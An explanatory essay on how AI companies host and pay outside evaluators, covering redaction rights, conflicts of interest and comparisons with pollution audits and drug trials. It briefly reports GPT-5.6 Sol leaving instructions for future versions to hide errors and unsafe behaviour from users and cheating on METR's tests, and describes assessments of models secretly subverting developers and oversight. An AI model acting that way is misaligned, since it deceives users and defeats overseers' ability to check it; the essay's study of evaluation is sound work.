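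That is a good reason to redact, but it applies most strongly to the evidence that readers most need. The facts that would explain why Anthropic's research has sped up are the same ones a rival would want in order to copy the speedup. Even full publication would have left some questions open, because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

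This assessment probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 on the scale of Brundage and colleagues. METR studied the company's research as a whole, but relied mainly on data that Anthropic supplied.

### From promises to agreements

On September 12, while METR was still working at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues explain that he saw them as a way to check that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". McCandlish says that METR's study of acceleration began well before Anthropic's promise and is separate from it.

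OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which it had accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi collects the main terms.

| Assessor | Task | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
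| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
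| Transluce, a research non-profit | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models. Both sides intend a further eight weeks in early 2027 |
| Goodfire, a company that analyses models' internals | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will also publish some of what it learns |

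Apollo's task shows what inside access can add. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider with an ordinary account could partly test the second claim. Testing the first requires training records, and testing the third requires logs of what the models did inside the company.

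UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. The Apollo researchers working inside OpenAI will get relevant code, data and training results, and can question intermediate versions of the models. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it looks bad.

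### What the assessors can publish

Evaluators' rights to discuss redactions have varied a lot, even within 2026.

| Work | The company's power over the text | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve all of it | That OpenAI's approval was required |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI could redact sensitive information from a broad summary | Nothing about the redactions without OpenAI's consent |
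| METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to October | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | That it had done so, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

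The summer pilot gave the assessors good access. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers were accompanied by OpenAI staff on site and used company devices that never left the building. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only the summary.

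Apollo's terms are a clear improvement on this. Readers still won't know OpenAI's real reason for each cut, but Apollo can at least warn them when a cut removes the main support for a conclusion.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule is defensible because employees can be wrong, as the polls at Anthropic suggest. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

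### "Employee-like access"

Critics said almost immediately that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She also objected, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. A real employee who had no Slack and could talk only to approved colleagues would struggle to do the job.

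METR also wanted a broader scope than it got. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents and gave the Hugging Face attack as an example. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". There is no evidence that the threat of a lawsuit shaped METR's scope, but a company facing one has a reason to prefer that outsiders study a training run rather than its internal incidents.

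thezvi makes what seems the most important criticism, that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators for that purpose. An assessor could find Apollo's four claims true and still not know whether managers had ignored a warning before a launch. Transluce's second assessment might partly fill this gap, since OpenAI intends to show it how test results affect release decisions.

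OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI is giving outsiders records that no university group has had, and policy advocate Nathan Calvin, one of the critics, considers these collaborations reasonable if they are a first step. But in its announcement, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", which is less than an employee gets and less than Altman promised. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain that difference, because Altman had chosen the standard himself.

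### The evaluators' own conditions

More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders had already set out what they would consider credible. Their open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared six days after Altman's promise. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff from METR and Transluce who signed in a personal capacity.

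One of the letter's five conditions is that evaluators should be independent, with full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings and no other significant business with the company. Apollo's right to publish its own conclusions gives it much of that editorial control. Goodfire meets the condition less well, because its work is mainly a service to OpenAI's researchers.

Companies should also host several organisations with different views and let them reveal where they disagree. OpenAI has chosen four, but each has a different task. If Apollo and METR never examine the same evidence, readers won't learn much from comparing their conclusions.

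The signatories accept redactions to protect intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, so they would allow many of the redactions OpenAI can make. But they want a time limit on the redaction process and direct contact with the company's board. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a problem for Transluce because companies now use their most capable models internally before release.

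The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including secure funding and some protection from lawsuits. Short agreements make retaliation hard to recognise. METR's second assessment and Transluce's follow-up both depend on OpenAI's continued cooperation, so the company could respond to an unwelcome report by letting talks about that work stall. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would give assessors less to lose from any one report.

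OpenAI's terms fall furthest short of the last condition, which is access equivalent to that of the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest a practical version of this rule, in which the company gives evaluators any information they ask for unless it has a specific reason to refuse and states it.

### Closeness and dependence

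Inside assessors can learn a lot from staff, who can explain an odd result or point to an undocumented problem. But who chooses the interviewees matters more than how many there are. Suppose that 5 of 200 relevant employees know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 15 at random has about a one-in-three chance of meeting any of the five. If the company chooses the 15, the chance could be zero. If employees can approach the assessor in confidence, the assessor could learn of the problem from any one of the five.

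Apollo's agreement largely closes that last route. OpenAI selects the approved employees, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee outside the approved group therefore couldn't discuss a complaint with them in detail without OpenAI knowing, and after the October dismissals, few are likely to try.

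OpenAI does have a reason to supervise these contacts. AI companies worry that assessors could carry secrets to rivals, and METR finished its work at Anthropic only 18 days before OpenAI signed its agreement. METR's staff may now know which methods are speeding up Anthropic's research, and they will soon study OpenAI's largest training run. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, limiting what they can take off site and making them wait before taking certain jobs. These measures would protect trade secrets without revealing to managers which employees have complained.

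Working closely with a company can also make an assessor too sympathetic to it. Six people who spend four months among OpenAI's researchers will rely on them for explanations, and may come to share their view of which risks matter. METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and six months later, after much closer contact, it still disputed the company's public account. But these disagreements were about estimates, and accusing a host of breaking its own rules would be a harder test of its independence.

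The evidence METR got at Anthropic was worth some loss of independence, because no outsider could have obtained it otherwise. The open letter's signatories treat embedded evaluation as a complement to broader access for independent researchers. A fixed expiry date for redactions would help connect the two. Methods that could help Anthropic's rivals in November 2026 will probably be little use to them a couple of years later, and publishing the redacted evidence then would let academics check whether METR had judged it correctly.

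## How independent are the independent evaluators?

METR has ties to the AI industry, although it disputed Anthropic's public account after spending 11 weeks at the company. In disclosures quoted by NPR, METR said that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in an evaluation had close personal relationships with company staff.

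Ties like these are hard to avoid because the field is small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, said that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with the people they assess. But anyone who distrusts OpenAI's own testers because of their shares, friendships and career plans should ask about the same things with outside testers.

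### Payment and free computation

Some evaluators charge the companies they test. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the group generally asks for a fair market price. The group refuses payment that depends on the result, and it refuses grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

Even under these rules, Apollo has an incentive to avoid harsh reports, because the client still decides whether to hire it again. Suppose a follow-up contract is worth $500,000, and a harsh report would lower an evaluator's chance of getting it from 80% to 60%. The report would cost the evaluator $100,000 in expected revenue, even though no contract ties payment to the findings.

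An evaluator may also do other business with the company it evaluates. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would host embedded evaluators from Accenture. The consulting firm already had a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so it could lose sales if its evaluators found something alarming. NPR reports that neither company's press release addressed this potential conflict.

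METR takes no payment from AI companies, but its *Featured Research* says that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could probably afford to pay for at least some of them, since El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that it raised $71 million in six months. Paying would remove one conflict, but METR would still need the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

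### The FrontierMath case

The field's best-known dispute about funding concerns FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch announced it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had scored 25.2%, while no other model had scored above 2%. At about the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

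In January 2025, an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, an online forum, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder to be open with the contributors. Epoch had told some, but not all, of them that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't named the company.

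OpenAI could also see most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't get. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, personally believed o3's score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model itself.

Epoch tested o3 when OpenAI released it in April 2025, and got a much lower score.

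| | OpenAI's test | Epoch's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | o3 before release | The released o3 |
| Problems | 180 | 290 |
| Harness | OpenAI's own | Epoch's, possibly less powerful |
| Computation | A very high setting | Possibly much less |
| Score | 25.2% | About 10% |

The gap of 15 points is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, and the change of problems probably doesn't fully explain it either. OpenAI's score means o3 solved about 45 of the original 180 problems. If Epoch's larger set included all 180, solving the same 45 would have given o3 about 16%, even if it had failed every new problem.

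Differences in the model, harness and computation probably explain most of the gap. OpenAI said it had optimised the released version for speed and practical use, and ARC Prize confirmed that this version differed from the o3 it had tested in December. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3, close to the one Epoch later got, but OpenAI emphasised the higher score in its announcement.

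The gap is weak evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, because such training should have helped the released model too. A better test would compare a model's scores on problems OpenAI could see with its scores on problems OpenAI couldn't. Epoch's more serious failure was accepting a contract that kept the funding secret. Mathematicians wrote problems without knowing who would own them, and for weeks readers thought FrontierMath had no connection to the companies whose models it would test.

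### Access and friendship

An evaluator that takes no money can still worry about losing access. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR said it had tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety. According to a reader's summary of one of the report's footnotes, METR also acknowledged that a company could have left the project silently at any time, and that METR had avoided some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships.

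METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future. But a customer or regulator would want a study of four companies to compare them. METR itself says that it changed what it published, which is stronger evidence of influence than most of the ties that critics cite.

The influence of friendship is harder to trace. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. The METR disclosure it quotes mentions only "strong social ties", which could mean friendship or marriage. Readers can't tell whether the accountants' rule would apply, so METR should be more specific, without naming the people involved.

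### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the closest thing evaluators have to a common rule on conflicts of interest. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations. The forum's chair works for Transluce, one of its members. METR reports against the standard and, according to its *Careers* page, also contributed to it.

The standard bars the company under test from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. For most other potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, it requires only that the evaluator disclose them. A checklist covers specific conflicts, such as someone working on the evaluation who also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

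*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, by the social scientist Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), is the most detailed criticism of these arrangements. It traces how people and money move between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. For example, the head of Guidelight, a Forum member, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and then ran the AI programme at the charity Longview Philanthropy. Bak-Coleman made his diagram of these links with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report errors.

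People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. After reading it, he published a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), arguing that the standard has many loopholes. It covers current jobs but not recent ones, past consulting or pending job offers. It doesn't expressly stop a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He also says it can't address evaluators' hope of future access and lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed.

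He gives four real examples. Most of the facts in them come from the people and organisations involved.

| Example | Would AEF-1's specific questions catch it? | Where the tie was already public |
|---|---|---|
| A METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn assessment | No, because the evaluator didn't work there yet | The disclosures in METR's report |
| Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and was credited on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI | No, because he had already left | His own website |
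| Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI, then co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o | No, because the consulting was over | His own website and the GPT-4o system card |
| Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI | Yes, if Anthropic still holds the shares | Goodfire's funding announcement |

The first example is less damning than it sounds. METR accurately answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, and it disclosed the job talks elsewhere in the same report. AEF-1's general rule on relevant conflicts arguably required that disclosure anyway. Bak-Coleman is right that the checklist should ask about such talks, because a less candid evaluator could answer every question truthfully without mentioning the talks.

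The Cunningham example supports him more strongly. He says the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's recent job at OpenAI. Readers could find the job on Cunningham's website, but few will look up everyone who worked on a report about four companies. By comparison, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman says the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers all four of OpenAI's assessors good choices. OpenAI and its customers should still know whether a competitor would profit from Goodfire's success, even though an investment from a rival doesn't make Goodfire incompetent.

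METR also has its own conflict-of-interest policy, and the test, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is better than a checklist because it can cover a job offer, a sibling's shares or a tie nobody has thought of yet, but METR's own staff have to guess how the outsider would react. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions (ETV Bharat), but he is even less neutral than METR's staff.

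None of this proves that METR's job-seeking evaluator favoured Anthropic, and METR's assessment included conclusions that were awkward for the company. METR could have avoided the question by letting the evaluator explain technical evidence but not help decide the conclusions.

### Donors and their shares

METR depends on donations. The funders it names include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the British government's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

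As METR states it, this rule bars even a $100 donation from an Anthropic engineer but doesn't mention investors, so someone who owns a large part of Anthropic can apparently give METR millions. In practice, METR has received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a more sensational claim, from a post by Kevin Bass. Bass argued that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two charitable organisations that in turn support METR. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the shares hadn't literally gone to his organisation.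 Protos didn't check Bass's claim, and METR doesn't name either organisation among its funders, though its list is incomplete.

Even so, a charity that owns shares in an AI company can have a large financial interest in the result of an evaluation. Forbes estimated that Moskovitz and his wife had donated up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. If a damaging report lowered that valuation by 1%, the shares would lose about $77 million in value, more than METR raised in six months. A donor who wants that money for malaria nets or AI safety has a reason to care about the loss, even if they don't benefit personally.

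There is no public evidence that a donor has tried to change one of METR's findings. But donors can influence an evaluator without trying to, because their funding decides which organisations can afford to operate.

### Belief about AI risk

People who think AI might cause a catastrophe are more likely to become evaluators, and to fund them. METR says it exists because humanity could lose control of AI systems. Many evaluators also have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about these risks built their own institutions outside universities. Until recently, most academics dismissed them as "very fringe", according to the AI professor David Krueger.

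Shared beliefs probably affect which questions evaluators ask more than the numbers they report. METR mainly studies loss of control, while the Mount Sinai researchers asked whether a chatbot would send a patient to hospital. If most evaluators shared the beliefs of METR's staff, the field could produce excellent work on rogue agents but very little on bad medical advice.

It's hard to say which conclusions these beliefs favour. An evaluator who fears AI may find it easier to believe an alarming result, but alarming results about capability can also attract investors. METR doesn't always choose the alarming figure. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, METR's standard rule gave the lowest of three possible estimates. Sceptics have beliefs too. Apple's researchers, for example, counted AI models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles.

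### Universities

University researchers also depend on industry. OpenAI supplied credits for the Princeton-led comparison of AI agents, and most of the people who exposed private testing on Chatbot Arena worked for Cohere, a rival developer. Bak-Coleman cites a Cochrane review that found manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies were more likely to favour the sponsor's product. Nobody has shown how large this effect is in AI evaluation, but academics aren't obviously more resistant to it than medical researchers.

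Some academics also have a stake in a company. Chatbot Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Ion Stoica, a professor there, co-founded the company that now runs Chatbot Arena. He also co-founded Databricks, which has released its own language models. Readers who see only his university affiliation would not know about either interest.

Universities have had rules on conflicts of interest for much longer than AI evaluators have. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires staff to avoid or mitigate financial conflicts, whether real or perceived. But a rule about money will do little to address the conflict of a researcher who needs an AI developer to keep their account open, or of one who wants a prestigious publication.

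The reward for striking results is probably the bigger problem for academics who take no industry money. For example, the Mount Sinai team's headline figure on missed emergencies came from only two conditions. This bias works against developers, so a university study that criticises a product is not automatically more trustworthy than a company's defence of it.

### Leaderboards and private test-makers

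A company that sells evaluations has to please its customers, and AI developers are often among them. Arena started selling evaluations in 2025, which gives it a commercial reason to keep good relations with the companies whose models it ranks. It also has a reason to keep its public ranking fair, because developers will pay less for evaluations that nobody believes.

Investors can create the same problem. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI* describes Forum AI as a company that promises "clear, independent feedback" on how models handle politics, foreign affairs and mental health. Its first $3 million included money from the venture fund of Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Two former Meta executives founded the company, and its partners include Stanford's AI institute and the Mount Sinai Health System. Forum AI may do good work, but in any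 comparison that included Perplexity or one of its rivals, it would need to disclose Perplexity's investment.

### Governments

Governments want their own AI industries to win. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's AI institute published an evaluation in which models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, performed worse and were less secure than American ones. The department presented this as evidence of American dominance. The comparison may well have been accurate, and outsiders could check parts of it because DeepSeek's models are free to download. But American officials would have had much less reason to publicise the opposite result.

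A government can also want people to use AI. The international network of state institutes dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It now gives building trust and supporting "confident adoption" as reasons for its work. A good test can help with that by showing people which products are reliable. But an institute that wants more people to use AI will find a reassuring result more convenient than one that deters businesses.

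### When rivals test each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on August 27. A competitor has the expertise to find faults, can afford the computation, and doesn't need the other company to hire it again. But it also profits when its rival looks bad, which is an obvious conflict of interest.

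*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic's researchers tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight, with some external safeguards switched off. They concluded that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were aligned at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but they had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially over misuse.

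OpenAI's half also contained some results that favoured its rival. Anthropic's models did well on tests of whether they followed their standing instructions when a user's requests conflicted with them. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models generally resisted jailbreaks.

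Praise for a competitor deserves more weight because it goes against the evaluator's commercial interest. But both companies also had reasons to be polite. Each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its rival's models, and both could present the exchange as a sign of responsibility. OpenAI also used the introduction to its report to say that GPT-5, launched after the tests, was substantially better in areas such as sycophancy (OpenAI, 2025).

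The exchange covered only public models and the tests each company chose to run. It worked as a check on particular claims, but the two companies share some interests. Neither would gain much from a finding that made the public distrust chatbots in general or persuaded a government to regulate both companies.

### Disclosure and recusal

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, lists disclosing potential conflicts of interest among the minimum steps evaluators should take. Disclosure lets readers decide how closely to check a result, and the risk of embarrassment may discourage the worst arrangements. It would have helped the FrontierMath contributors, who could have refused to take part. But disclosure doesn't show how much a conflict changed the result. Someone who learns that an evaluator has friends at Anthropic doesn't know whether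 to adjust an estimate of 2 to 1.9, to 3, or not at all.

Recusal is better when one person has a direct stake and somebody else can do the work. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company. Berkeley Lab's *Conflict of Interest in Research* (2025) goes further for some of its research partnerships, barring employees from a substantial role if they or a near relative knowingly hold a significant interest. Bak-Coleman gives an invented example in which a man evaluates his sister's company while she holds his shares. A rule like Berkeley Lab's would cover this case, but none of AEF-1's specific questions would.

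Strict recusal could remove too many experts from such a small field. Bak-Coleman describes a useful compromise from American heart associations, which let a panel member with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects. An AI evaluator could do the same with a former OpenAI employee, who may know where to find a crucial log but shouldn't decide what it shows. Anyone negotiating a job with OpenAI should probably leave the assessment altogether, because the company could reward them directly.

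Recusal can't fix a conflict that affects the whole organisation. If METR needs Anthropic's permission to study Anthropic's next model, replacing one METR employee with another doesn't remove the conflict.

### Can several evaluators correct one another?

Using several evaluators helps most when they have different reasons to make mistakes. Suppose three evaluators examine the same model, and each has a 30% chance of missing or playing down a serious problem. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

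Now suppose the three evaluators share a weakness, such as fear of losing access, that makes them all fail together 20% of the time. The rest of the time, each fails independently with a probability of 12.5%. Each evaluator still has a 30% chance of failing, but the chance that all three fail is now slightly over 20%. Adding a hundred more evaluators with the same weakness wouldn't bring it below 20%.

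Many of today's evaluators depend on one another or on the same funders and companies. The AI Security Institute helps fund METR and also works with it. Several members of the AI Evaluator Forum rely on the same small group of charities, and nearly all outside testers depend on the same few companies for access. The number of organisations therefore overstates the number of independent opinions.

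The argument over Chatbot Arena is a more encouraging example. Neither side was neutral, but Cohere's researchers exposed the private testing, and the leaderboard's operators gave a better estimate of its effect. Readers learned more from both sides than they would have from either alone.

That worked because both sides published enough for others to compare their claims. Embedded assessors with separate tasks, like OpenAI's four, can't correct one another this way. To make that possible, a company would have to give the same records to at least two assessors with different funders.

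## Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

In several other fields, companies choose and pay the people who check them, and researchers have measured the effects. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where an experiment changed who hired and paid pollution auditors and compared the auditors' reports with actual pollution levels.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996, the state's High Court ordered many heavily polluting factories to have a private firm audit them every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical degrees and new certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate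 report.

These safeguards didn't work. Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

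The researchers and the regulator tested a new system for two years on about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

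Towards the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at some factories under the old system. This gave the researchers a fair comparison.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of dust and soot readings as just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

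Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new one. So the result can't be due entirely to better auditors joining the new system.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction came from water pollution at the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system also account for part of the difference, and the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

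The dirtiest factories likely changed most because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories. Honest reports probably reduced pollution only because the regulator could act on them.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at factories under the new system jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise when it began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. For example, without random assignment of auditors, a factory could still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again, and without repeat checks, the factory could bribe the auditor.

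In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state. Software now picks the auditors, so officials can't favour anyone. But *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that the state still hadn't introduced the on-site rechecks by 2019. It suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay. The experiment therefore supports a stricter system than the one Gujarat adopted. Two other states considered the model but continued to let factories certify themselves.

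### Drug trials

Drug companies pay for much of the research on their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. A risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
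|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

If 60% of independent studies found that a product worked, the first ratio implies that about 76% of sponsored studies would. The result on harms is too uncertain to be useful.

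The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, including selective reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who got which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83).

Some of the bias may come from choices that the standard checks miss. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how the question is framed and the "spin" in the conclusions. A company can run a trial flawlessly and still mislead doctors by comparing its drug with a weak rival. AI developers could mislead in the same way through their choice of harness or rival model.

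Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, which is stronger than Cochrane's own ratings of moderate and low quality. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they expect a drug to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias.

Later data fit the same pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials with only industry funding and 80.1% of those with a mixture of funders. This comparison has the same weakness, because companies may fund trials alone for the drugs they trust most.

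Independent researchers can exaggerate too. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger effects in animal studies of statins, a type of heart drug, when industry hadn't funded them. But 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. Removing the sponsor may remove one bias but leave the researchers' own interest in a striking result.

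### Enron and the credit ratings

The best-known auditing failure is Arthur Andersen's audit of the energy company Enron. Tech Policy Press recounts that Andersen also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

One scandal can't show how often auditors behave this way, but it shows that the audit fee may not be the main problem. The United States later barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI, under which an evaluator couldn't sell a developer advice on fixing the problems it found.

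Duflo and colleagues also describe how banks paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. They cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

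### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from Gujarat is that the same audit firms behaved differently under different rules. Training, licensing and character checks for evaluators may all be worthwhile, but Gujarat's old system failed even though its auditors were qualified, licensed and barred from staying with one factory for long. An AI law that offers only these protections could fail in the same way.

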